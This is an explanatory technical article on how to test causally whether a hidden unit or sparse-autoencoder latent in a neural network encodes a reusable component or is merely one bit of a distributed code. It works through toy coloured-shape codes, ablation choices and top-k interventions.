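# Causal tests for whether a shared hidden unit encodes a reusable component

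## What separates a component unit from a code-bit unit

An artificial neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The layers between the network's input and output are its *hidden layers*. Each entry in a hidden layer's output is a *hidden unit*, and its value on a given input is the unit's *activation*. To understand how a trained network works, researchers often begin with single units. They collect the inputs on which a unit is active and try to name what those inputs share.

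Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active on fire engines, tomatoes and stop signs. It may stand for red on its own and make the same contribution to later layers wherever red occurs, in which case it is a *component unit*. But training may instead have given each kind of object an arbitrary pattern of active units, and this unit may simply belong to all three patterns. It is then a *code-bit unit*, whose activity means something only together with the other active units.

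Neuroscientists and psychologists argued over the same distinction long before anyone could inspect a language model. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe wrote in 1995 that under distributed coding single units "cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units" (quoted in Roy 2012, *A theory of the brain*). Roy also describes a 1981 model of reading that has one unit for each letter. The unit for *t* is active for many words but stands for *t* in all of them, so a unit can be active for many different things without being a code bit. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland point out that the letter layer of the same model is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, so anyone who calls a unit a component has to say which parts they mean.

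### Layers with few active units

The question comes up most sharply in layers where only a few units are active at a time. A *top-k layer* keeps its k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. If $x_i$ is the input to unit $i$ and $\tau_k(x)$ is the k-th largest of these values, the unit puts out

$$y_i = f(x_i) \ \text{ if } x_i \ge \tau_k(x), \qquad y_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

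where $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained language models with such layers, 1,024 or 2,048 units wide and with 64 units active. Only the last two layers stayed dense.

Most networks have no top-k layers, and most of the evidence about sparse units comes from a second network that researchers fit to an ordinary one. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns to rewrite a model's activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

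$$h \approx c + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the model's activation space, and $z_i$ is the activation of *latent* $i$, which is zero for most latents on any one input. Some SAEs choose the active latents by the top-k rule. Below, each latent counts as a unit with output direction $d_i$. However, the latents are units of the fitted dictionary, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a good reconstruction does not show that they match anything the model itself uses.

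A layer with few active units has to reuse them. With $n$ units of which $k$ are active, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible patterns. For $n = 1{,}024$ and $k = 64$, that is about $5 \times 10^{102}$ patterns, or 341 bits, before counting how strongly each unit is active. If each unit stood for one thing, the layer could represent only 1,024 things, far too few even for the 32,000 word pieces in the vocabulary of Takahashi and colleagues' models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the general situation as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

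If each input activates 64 of 1,024 units, the average unit is active on one input in sixteen, whatever the code. Activity on many varied inputs is therefore almost no evidence of whether a unit is a component unit or a code-bit unit.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

Units that are either on or off can represent the sixteen objects made by combining four colours with four shapes. In 1989 Thorpe drew four ways of coding coloured shapes, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses them to make a new point.

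The *local* code has sixteen units, one per object. A later unit can therefore use a weighted sum to pick out any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. None of the other codes allows this, though using a unit for every object looks wasteful. The local code has no unit for red, but a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a property) would still find red by adding up the units for the red objects. Olah thinks the code still has no "red" feature, which is a reason to be careful about what a successful probe proves.

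The *compositional* code, which Thorpe called semi-local, has one unit per colour and one per shape. Eight units are enough, and a green square turns on two of them. Each unit is a component unit in the purest form, because it is on for four objects and contributes the same part to all four.

Four on-off units are enough for a *dense* code, because they have sixteen patterns, one for each object. If the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, each unit is on for eight objects that may have nothing in common. Because all sixteen patterns are in use, none is left for two objects at once or for a purple square with rounded corners. A weighted sum of the units can also no longer pick out most colours or shapes.

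In the *mixed* code, each part is represented by a pair of units. A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Green is a reusable part here, just as it is in the compositional code. But unit A also helps to code another colour, so A alone is a code bit and the component is the pair. Trained networks often spread features over several neurons like this, so a correct conclusion about one neuron may not hold for the network as a whole.

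Olah argues that these codes differ in two separate ways, not just in how local or distributed they are. *Composition* means that independent features combine to describe a thing. *Superposition* means that a layer stores more items than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns. Both draw on the same capacity, so more of one leaves less room for the other. A layer of $m$ on-off units has $2^m$ patterns. Representing $n$ features that can occur in any combination takes $2^n$ patterns, so $m$ units hold at most $m$ such features. If the items never combine, the same units can hold up to $2^m$ of them, although a later layer then needs a nonlinear step to read them. For example, eight units can hold up to eight features that combine freely, or up to 256 items that never combine.

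Real cases fall in between. Most features are rare and most combinations of them never occur, which leaves unused patterns that can encode other features. This makes the mixed code possible, but it also means that a layer's code can't be inferred from its width and sparsity. Sixty-four active units may encode sixty-four separate properties of the input, form one arbitrary codeword, or encode a few dozen properties with several units each.

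### Polysemantic units and superposition

"Polysemantic" and "superposition" are easy to confuse with "code bit". A unit is *polysemantic* if it is observed to be active on several unrelated properties. *Superposition* is one explanation for this, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to represent, for example, five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but when they were rare it stored more of them along overlapping directions, which caused some interference.

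Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a version that can be checked by hand. Three colours share two units, with red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first unit is $-\tfrac12$ for both pure green and pure blue, so only the second unit distinguishes them. Mixtures of all three colours cause collisions. For example, a medium salmon maps to $(\tfrac13, 0)$, the same point as a dark red. If at most two of the three colours are present, every mixture has its own point.

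Polysemantic units also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles, each on its own unit, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, but the features are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation recovers them fully. A unit that looks polysemantic may therefore be a code bit, it may respond to features whose directions don't line up with the units, or it may be a component whose inputs share something the observer has missed.

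### Why activations cannot settle the matter

The last possibility is hard to rule out. In recordings from the human brain, one neuron was active for pictures of Jennifer Aniston. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite these recordings as evidence that neurons carry several concepts, since the neuron was also active for Lisa Kudrow. But the two actresses starred together in the sitcom *Friends*, so the responses fit either a code bit that two patterns share or a component for the show's cast. Testing more pictures would help but wouldn't settle the question. Plaut and McClelland argue that proving a neuron is active for only one thing would require testing every possible stimulus.

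It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and see a common property where there is none. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. In one collection of text, the sentences that activated it most looked like song titles. In a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the top sentences were unrelated in meaning to song titles. Shi and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the 25 neurons they examined and 82% of 33 random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Since annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, a convincing list of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron encodes a common property.

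A unit can be most active on an image patch that doesn't contain what activated it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), an SAE latent labeled "Despair" is most active on a patch of bare floor, but attribution traces that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

Selectivity scores use a formula instead of an observer's judgment, but they are still statistics of activations. Takahashi and colleagues compute a unit's *token entropy*, $-\sum_d p_d \log p_d$, where $p_d$ is the share of the unit's average activation that falls on token $d$. It is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. Their top-k layers score 6 to 7, against about 9.4 in the early layers of an ordinary model. If the logarithm is natural, 6 to 7 is what an even spread over 400 to 1,100 tokens would give, so these units are selective only by comparison. The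 score also does not reliably distinguish components from code bits. A component for past tense would score high because it would be active on thousands of verbs, while a code bit in the patterns of three common words would score low.

The second score, semantic entropy, is based on the tokens' embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent them. It measures how much the similarities between pairs of embeddings vary, so a set of tokens that are all equally unrelated would also get a low score.

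The usual evaluation of an SAE latent measures how well a written explanation predicts when the latent is active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls this approach "entirely correlational", and the description fits every method in this group, because they all relate a unit to the inputs. A component differs from a code bit in what the later layers do with the unit, so telling them apart requires changing the unit and observing the effect.

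### Interventions, and what a component predicts

*Ablation* means replacing a unit's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and then rerunning the rest of the model. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) uses "ablation" only for zeroing and "patching" for copying activations from a reference input. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes a 2020 method that copies in values from another input to measure how much of an effect on the output passes through individual neurons. *Steering* means adding to the unit's activation, or adding its output direction, and then rerunning the rest of the model.

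The *context* is everything about the input other than the unit under test, including which other units are active. The *readout* is the downstream quantity in which the experimenter measures an effect. It may be an output score (a *logit*), a probability or accuracy on a task. Write $y(c, a)$ for the list of all output scores when the context is $c$ and the unit's activation is $a$. Changing $a$ to $a'$ then gives the *effect vector*

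$$e(c) = y(c, a') - y(c, a).$$

A large effect vector shows that the unit matters, and no more. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and place causal use, which takes ablation or steering to show, well above the claim that a property is decodable. Code bits pass that bar too. Take one bit out of a codeword and the later layers read a different codeword, or none. The useful evidence is in how $e(c)$ behaves as the context varies, and here a component makes three predictions:

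1. **Consistency.** The same intervention changes the same thing in every context. Removing a red unit lowers the scores for red things, whether the picture shows a tomato or a fire engine.
2. **Additivity.** Effects add to those of co-active units. Removing the red unit and the square unit together changes the scores by $e_{\text{red}}(c) + e_{\text{square}}(c)$.
3. **Context-independence.** The unit's downstream contribution has the same direction and the same size whatever else is active, so $e(c)$ is one fixed vector for a fixed change in activation.

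Context-independence is the most demanding of the three requirements, and if it holds fully, it implies the other two. If removing the red unit has the same effect whether or not the square unit is on, then the effect of removing both must be the sum of their separate effects. Separate tests are still useful because nobody can try every context, and because a unit may push towards red in every picture but twice as hard in some as in others. By contrast, flipping the same bit of an arbitrary code may turn a green square into a red circle and a blue triangle into a white square.

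Each prediction can fail for a genuine component. Plaut and McClelland note that most theories with dedicated units assume several redundant copies of each. If two units both encode red, removing one may barely change the output while removing both eliminates red, so their effects don't add even though each unit is a component. The readout can also hide a constant contribution, since a probability already at 0.99 can barely rise. And *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) observes that nonlinear interactions make the effects of single units depend strongly on the input and on the activity of other units. No unit several layers from the output can be expected to have exactly context-independent effects, so the tests have to measure how closely a unit fits each prediction.

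A component unit may also be inactive in a context where the part it encodes is plainly present. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 chains of phrases by putting up to five adjectives in front of a noun, and recorded which SAE latents were active on the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's latents switched off, and more did so as adjectives were added, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Some loss is unavoidable in a top-k SAE, because every latent that enters the top k pushes another one out. But Bolik and colleagues found the same instability in SAEs without a fixed k, and they doubt that overlap between latent directions can explain its size.

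Code bits can also pass these tests. If the layer maps linearly to the logits, every unit in it has a fixed, additive effect on them, so all three predictions hold regardless of what the unit means. A code bit can also pass if the test contexts are too narrow. Suppose unit A in the mixed code helps to code both green and blue, but the test pictures contain no blue objects. Removing A then damages green every time, so A looks like a green unit.

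## A worked example with sixteen coloured shapes

Both of these ways for a code bit to pass appear in an example small enough to check by hand. It has sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours (red, green, blue, yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star), and three codes adapted from Thorpe's. Each unit is on (1) or off (0), and removing a unit means switching it from 1 to 0.

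Code A is the compositional code again, with eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape.

Code B has four units. The first two, $b_1$ and $b_2$, encode the colour: red is 11, green 10, blue 01 and yellow 00. The other two, $b_3$ and $b_4$, encode the shape: circle is 10, square 11, triangle 01 and star 00. A red circle is therefore 1110.

Code C also has four units, $c_1$ to $c_4$, but here a random shuffle decided which object gets which pattern:

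| Code C | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1100 | 1010 | 0111 | 1101 |
| green | 0011 | 0010 | 0100 | 0110 |
| blue | 0101 | 1001 | 0001 | 1011 |
| yellow | 1111 | 1000 | 0000 | 1110 |

By construction, A is made of component units and C of code-bit units. B is harder to classify.

### A linear readout passes every unit

Suppose the later layers give every object a score, adding a point for each unit whose state matches the object's pattern and subtracting a point for each unit whose state doesn't. If $p_{oi}$ is the state of unit $i$ in the pattern for object $o$, and $x_i$ is the unit's current state, the score is

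$$S_o(x) = \sum_i (2p_{oi} - 1)(2x_i - 1).$$

Each bracket is +1 for "on" and −1 for "off", so the product is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The object in the picture gets the highest score, 8 in code A and 4 in codes B and C.

Removing a unit changes one term of the sum. Objects whose pattern includes the unit lose 2 points, and all other objects gain 2. The table gives the full effect vector for one unit from each code. The four numbers in each cell are in the order circle, square, triangle, star.

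| Scores of | A: remove the red unit | B: remove $b_1$ | C: remove $c_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| red objects | −2 −2 −2 −2 | −2 −2 −2 −2 | +2 −2 −2 +2 |
| green objects | +2 +2 +2 +2 | −2 −2 −2 −2 | −2 −2 +2 −2 |
| blue objects | +2 +2 +2 +2 | +2 +2 +2 +2 | +2 +2 +2 −2 |
| yellow objects | +2 +2 +2 +2 | +2 +2 +2 +2 | −2 +2 +2 −2 |

Eight objects turn on $c_3$, and the last column is the same for all of them. Removing $c_3$ and $c_4$ together changes each score by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. So a unit whose meaning was assigned by a shuffle can perfectly pass the tests of consistency, additivity and context-independence.

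This has nothing to do with the particular scoring rule. Take any readout of the form $y = b + \sum_i x_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the fixed list of weights from unit $i$ to the outputs. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$, removing it gives

$$e_i = -a_i w_i ,$$

which contains no other unit. Removing units $i$ and $j$ gives $-a_i w_i - a_j w_j = e_i + e_j$. A stronger activation makes the effect larger but cannot turn it in a new direction.

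In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove the additivity half of this for SAE latents. Their proof assumes only that the rest of the model is linear, apart from a constant, over the states the experiment visits. They kept or removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt and measured the additivity residual, the share of variation that separate effects cannot explain. With a linear readout in place of the real one, the largest median residual over 11 controls was about $10^{-13}$, which is zero up to rounding error. With the models' real outputs, the median was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, so a perfect additivity score mostly reflects the linearity of the readout.

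Training can produce the same situation without anyone designing it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. They penalised the fourth power of the error, so large errors on a few inputs raise the loss sharply. The trained network gives each input a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another codeword of the same length, the largest output was always the second codeword's. So the pattern of active neurons identifies the input, and a single neuron is a code bit. But the decoder after these neurons is a fixed matrix, so removing a neuron at a given activation must shift the 100 outputs by the same amounts whichever of its codewords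 turned it on.

The linear readout still separates the codes if we look at what the effect changes instead of whether it repeats. In the table above, removing the red unit lowers one whole row. Averaged over colours, every shape gains the same 1 point, so the differences between shapes stay the same. Removing $b_1$ lowers two whole rows and leaves every shape's average at 0. Removing $c_3$ moves the averages for green, blue, triangles and stars by a point each, in no useful pattern, and most of its effect falls on individual objects.

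### Detectors that need the whole pattern

A score that gives credit for partial matches doesn't yet recognise anything. In codes B and C, four wrong objects always score 2 when the right one scores 4. If only a red square should trigger some response, a later unit has to fire for the whole pattern and for nothing less, which takes a nonlinear step. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about how the brain represents position, makes the same point about positions encoded by overlapping sets of cells. For the four-unit codes, the detector

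$$D_o(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}S_o(x) - 1\right)$$

is 1 if all four units match the pattern for object $o$ and 0 otherwise.

With these detectors, removing $c_3$ turns every object that uses it into another object:

| In the picture | Detected after removing $c_3$ | Property that survives |
|---|---|---|
| red square | yellow square | shape |
| red triangle | blue circle | neither |
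| green circle | blue triangle | neither |
| green square | yellow triangle | neither |
| green star | green triangle | colour |
| blue star | blue square | colour |
| yellow circle | red star | neither |
| yellow star | red circle | neither |

The three survivals are luck. Under a random assignment, the new object is equally likely to be any of the other fifteen, of which three share the old colour, three share the old shape and nine share neither. Each removal therefore has a one in five chance of preserving the shape, and an experimenter who tried only the red square would see what might look like the removal of a colour component. Such a coincidence is much less likely across several objects. If a random code bit is on for three objects of the same colour and different shapes, the chance that removing it preserves all three shapes is about 1 in 64.

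Unit $c_4$ is easier to misinterpret, because it happens to be on for all four blue objects. Removing it turns the blue circle into a green triangle, the blue square into a yellow square, the blue triangle into a yellow triangle and the blue star into a red square, so blue disappears every time. But $c_4$ is also on for the green circle, which becomes a green square without it, and for the red star, which becomes a red circle. It is therefore not the blue unit, although anyone who tested only blue pictures would conclude that it was.

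Coincidences like this are common in small codes. A given unit of a random four-bit code is on for all four objects of a given colour or shape with probability $\binom{12}{4}/\binom{16}{8} = 1/26$. Four units and eight properties make 32 pairs, so a shuffle contains an average of 1.2 such coincidences.

In Code B, by contrast, removing $b_1$ turns red objects blue and green objects yellow, and never changes the shape. The resulting colour depends on $b_2$, the other colour bit.

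In code A, removing the red unit from a red square leaves it with no colour. The square unit stays on, but no object detector fires, because each one needs a colour as well as a shape. An experimenter who looked only at object detectors would therefore think the shape had gone too. A detector for squares of any colour still fires, and the linear scores also show that the shape is intact, since all four squares tie for first place with 6 points each.

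### Why true components fail additivity

The simplest detector for a conjunction has two inputs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, write "$x_i$ and $x_j$" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$. For code A this gives a red-square detector, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$, with these outputs:

| | square unit on | square unit off |
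|---|---|---|
| red unit on | 1 | 0 |
| red unit off | 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit from a red square lowers the output by 1. If the two effects added, removing both units would lower it by 2, but the output can only fall by 1. Statisticians measure the discrepancy as $y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$, where the subscripts give the states of the two units. Here it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, whereas zero would mean that the effects add. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the same formula for patients who receive two treatments, one or neither.

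So two of the purest component units fail the additivity test. Code bits fail it in the same way, since any two active units of an object in code C also have an interaction of exactly 1 on that object's detector.

A better choice of units would not have helped. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, point out that a linear readout of a code with one unit per part can only add up a value for each part, so its outputs for a red square and a green circle must have the same sum as its outputs for a red circle and a green square. A red-square detector needs the first sum to be 1 and the second to be 0. Any network that detects red squares from separate colour and shape units therefore needs an interaction between colour and shape somewhere after those units.

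The size of the interaction is also a poor guide to the units, because the later layer sets it. Adler and colleagues found that trained networks use soft versions of these detectors, in which the later layer's threshold $b$ need not be 1. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - b)$, the interaction is $b$ when $b$ is between 0 and 1, and $2 - b$ when $b$ is between 1 and 2. The same two components can therefore produce any interaction from 0 to 1, depending on $b$.

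Geneticists face a version of this problem and have worked out which interactions a change of scale can remove. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) found, in data on about 300,000 people, that genetic effects on height differed between men and women with a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-29}$. When the researchers took the logarithm of height, the difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.09$). But if a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, no change of scale that keeps the values in the same order can remove that interaction.

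A sign reversal is therefore better evidence against a component than effects that fail to add. Code C shows such a reversal with a readout that is 1 for red objects and 0 for all others. Removing $c_3$ from a red triangle lowers the readout from 1 to 0, while removing it from a yellow circle produces a red star and raises the readout from 0 to 1. No rescaling of the readout can give these two effects the same sign. Removing the red unit in code A never makes an object red, and neither does removing $b_1$ in code B.

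This works only if the readout measures the property itself. With a detector for "red or square, but not both", even a good red unit has effects of opposite sign on different shapes, because removing red switches the detector on for a red square and off for a red circle.

### Crossing colours with shapes

Consistency and additivity therefore depend on the readout as much as on the unit. Code A differs from code C in selectivity, because the intervention in code A changes one property and leaves the other unchanged across every combination of colour and shape. Testing every combination matters because some units, such as $c_4$, appear selective until the experimenter tests a green circle.

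Neuroscientists run a similar cross-context test on neural recordings. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, describe training a linear decoder to distinguish circles from triangles using only red objects, then testing it on blue ones. The decoder transfers if colour and shape have separate directions in neural activity space, and fails if the four colour-shape combinations sit at random points.

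They applied this test to two monkeys that performed the same task equally well. While the first monkey looked at the cue, a decoder could read the rule from its neurons, but did no better than chance in conditions it hadn't trained on. A decoder for the cue's shape did transfer to those conditions. In the second monkey, the rule decoder transferred and the shape decoder didn't. As with the probe for red in the local code, successful decoding doesn't imply a reusable code. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* crosses two colours with two shapes and two widths, and averages the decoder's performance over 36 ways of splitting the conditions between training and testing.

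These decoders provide only observational evidence, but the same crossing also works for interventions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called RAVEL, which applies this crossing to facts about cities. The experimenter copies part of a language model's internal representation from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If that part encodes only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give the right language and continent for Paris. Country corresponds to colour here, and the other facts to shape.

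### A bit within one property

The result of crossing contexts for unit $b_1$ in code B depends on which properties vary. If the colour stays red and only the shape varies, removing $b_1$ turns the circle, square, triangle and star blue without changing their shapes, so $b_1$ looks like a component that makes things red instead of blue. If the colour varies too, removing $b_1$ also turns green into yellow, and the effect can't be described without mentioning $b_2$.

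Additivity also holds between colour and shape but fails within colour. Suppose separate detectors read the colour and the shape. Starting from a red square, removing $b_1$ alone gives a blue square, removing $b_3$ alone gives a red triangle, and removing both gives a blue triangle, so the two effects add exactly. But removing $b_1$ alone gives blue, removing $b_2$ alone gives green, and removing both gives yellow, which neither removal produces on its own. So $b_1$ is reusable with respect to shape and a code bit with respect to colour.

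$b_1$ could still count as a component, because it is on for exactly the red and green objects and so stands for "red or green". If a later layer uses that grouping, perhaps because apples come in those two colours, then $b_1$ is a component unit for that layer. If no later layer does, the grouping is an accident of how the colours got their patterns. The same argument could be made for $c_3$, but there the "property" is a list of eight objects with no shorter description in terms of colour and shape.

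Requiring the same effect in every context would put $b_1$ in the same class as $c_3$, even though one of them never affects the shape. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, found this mistake in existing measures of whether a code is built from parts. They wrote nine codes for describing coloured shapes and scored them with seven metrics. Six of the codes follow a definite rule in which a symbol does not simply contribute one fixed colour or shape. In one of these, colours and shapes are numbered, and the message gives their difference and their sum. Most of the metrics gave such codes low scores, as they did codes with randomly assigned messages. Only tree reconstruction error, which learns how the parts combine instead of assuming it, gave all six high scores.

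## Choosing the contexts, the intervention and the output to measure

The objects in the worked example differed only in colour and shape, the units were either on or off, and any number of them could be on at once. None of this holds in a language model. The experimenter has to decide which inputs to use, what value to substitute for the unit's, where in the layer to put it, and what to measure afterwards. Each of these choices can make a code bit look like a component or hide a real one.

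### Contexts that share a word or a template

Suppose an SAE latent seems to represent finance, and removing it has much the same effect in twenty sentences about banks. If all twenty contain the word "bank", the latent may encode the word instead of the topic, or it may be one part of a pattern that encodes the word.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured how common this confusion is. The study paired sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither, and compared which neurons were active at the target word. Across 407 ambiguous words and nine models, activations were more similar when sentences shared only the word than when they shared only the meaning. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The problem persisted in SAEs, where 18% to 36% of the latents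 active on these words responded about equally to both senses. One of these latents was active for 232 different ambiguous words and on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but a latent that is active on so many unrelated words could just as well be a code bit.

The same crossing gives a better test of the finance latent. A finance component should have similar effects on "bank" in the financial sense and on "lender", and no effect on "bank" in the sense of a riverbank. A unit for the word "bank" would still be a component unit, but it would affect both senses of "bank" and not "lender". A code bit could be active in any of these sentences and have a different effect in each.

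Ait Hou and Hwa also set groups of 142 GPT-2 neurons to their average activations. Doing this to the neurons selective for one sense of a word raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. The result was much weaker for the neurons selective for the other sense. Intervening on them raised perplexity by 0.55, while intervening on a random group of the same size lowered it by 0.64 on the same sentences.

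Templates cause a similar problem. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) grouped their prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens. When they pooled the groups within a task, differences between groups made up 63% to 82% of the typical coefficient of a linear probe, depending on the model. An experimenter should therefore cross the template with the other properties, so that every value of the supposed component appears in every template.

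The experimenter should hold some combinations out of the search for a unit, because a search over many units will find some that look consistent by chance. With four colours and four shapes, the experimenter can choose and label the unit on twelve combinations and test it on the other four, picked so that each colour and each shape appears once among them. The grid should also include contexts in which the unit is active but the supposed part is absent, such as the green circle for unit $c_4$.

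In text, the experimenter also has to choose the token at which to test the latent. The usual choice is the token where the latent is most active, but Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that the choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in measured effects, more than the choice of latent and the choice of SAE combined. Neither the token's position in the text nor the strength of the activation explained much of the variation between tokens. A test at one token per latent can't show whether the effect is stable, so tests should cover several tokens, including some where the latent is only moderately active. They should leave out the special token at the start of the text, because including it lowered the explained variance of one public SAE from 0.863 to −3.5.

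### What value to put in the unit's place

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the obvious replacement for a unit's activation, need not be neutral for a model. This objection is weaker for sparse units, which are already zero on most inputs.

Replacing a sparse unit's activation with its average (mean ablation) works badly because it partly switches the unit on in contexts where it was off. If a unit has activation 8 on one input in sixteen and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, so mean ablation lowers the activation by 7.5 where the unit was active and raises it by 0.5 everywhere else. In a top-k layer, 0.5 may also be a value the layer never produces.

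There is a less obvious problem with averaging the effects afterwards. Let $z$ be the unit's activation in a context and $g$ the slope of the readout with respect to it. For small changes, replacing $z$ with a fixed value $r$ changes the readout by about $(r - z)g$. The average over contexts is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-z)g] = (r - \mathbb{E}[z])\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \mathrm{cov}(z, g).$$

With zero ablation, $r = 0$ and both terms remain. With mean ablation over the same contexts, $r = \mathbb{E}[z]$ and only the covariance remains. A perfect component has the same slope in every context, so its covariance is zero and mean ablation has no average effect. Mean ablation still lowers the unit's contribution where the unit is strongly active and raises it elsewhere, but these changes cancel in the average. The experimenter should therefore look at the effect in each context.

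Guo and colleagues derived this split and measured both terms for SAE latents in four language models. Their reference value was the average for a whole task, so the first term did not vanish within their smaller groups of prompts. Depending on the model, the covariance was larger than the first term for 17% to 52% of latent-task pairs under zero ablation and 22% to 52% under mean ablation. A large covariance means that the slope changes with the unit's activation, which would not happen if the component made a fixed contribution. But most individual estimates are noisy. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, only 27 of 227 covariances under zero ablation were statistically distinguishable from zero.

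Replacing a unit's activation with its value from a *matched input* avoids arbitrary constants. To test a red unit on a red square, the experimenter copies in its activation from a green square in an otherwise identical prompt. A true red unit is off for the green square, so this gives the same result as zeroing. One matched input is not enough, however, because a code bit may be on for both objects. In code C, $c_3$ is on for both squares, so copying its value changes nothing, although zeroing it turns the red square into a yellow one.

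The size of the change also varies from pair to pair, whichever replacement the experimenter uses. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes each replacement as a dose, measured relative to the difference between the two inputs in a pair. Mean ablation gives a neutral dose on average, but not for each pair, and pairs with similar activations get the largest doses. So experimenters should report the size of the change in activation with every measured effect.

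How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on how much of the network the experimenter replaces. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the measured effect of removing a set of components varied by only seven points across zero, mean and resampled values. When the experiment kept those components and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions stayed the same with zeros, but only 3% did with values from other inputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws each random replacement value once and reuses it in every condition, so differences between conditions can't come from the draw.

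For a sparse unit, zeroing is a reasonable default, with matched values as a check.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

A full factorial design can need thousands of runs. Multiplying the slope $g$ by the planned change in activation estimates the effects with less compute, because one backward pass through the model gives the slopes for every unit on a prompt. Guo and colleagues compared these estimates with real ablations of single latents. Where the ablation had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear probe. The estimated sizes were less reliable. Their average correlation with the real effects was above 0.94 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but below 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

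The effects of large interventions are harder to predict. When Guo and colleagues steered by a latent's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of pairs, compared with 65% to 74% at five times that strength.

Gradients are therefore useful for deciding which units and contexts to test. They cannot test additivity, because in any network the gradient estimate for removing two units together equals the sum of the estimates for removing each one separately.

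### Before or after the top-k selection

In a top-k layer, the experimenter can change the unit's value before or after the selection. For example, with five units, $k = 2$ and inputs $(5, 4, 3, 1, 0.5)$, the layer keeps the two largest values and outputs $(5, 4, 0, 0, 0)$.

| Intervention | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unit 1 before selection | (0, 4, 3, 0, 0) | (−5, 0, +3, 0, 0) |
| Remove unit 1 after selection | (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) | (−5, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
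| Raise unit 4 to 6 before selection | (5, 0, 0, 6, 0) | (0, −4, 0, +6, 0) |
| Raise unit 4 to 6 after selection | (5, 4, 0, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 0, +6, 0) |

If unit 1 is removed before selection, unit 3, which ranked third, is selected in its place. Raising unit 4 causes it to replace unit 2. In both cases the experiment measures the effect of replacing one unit with another.

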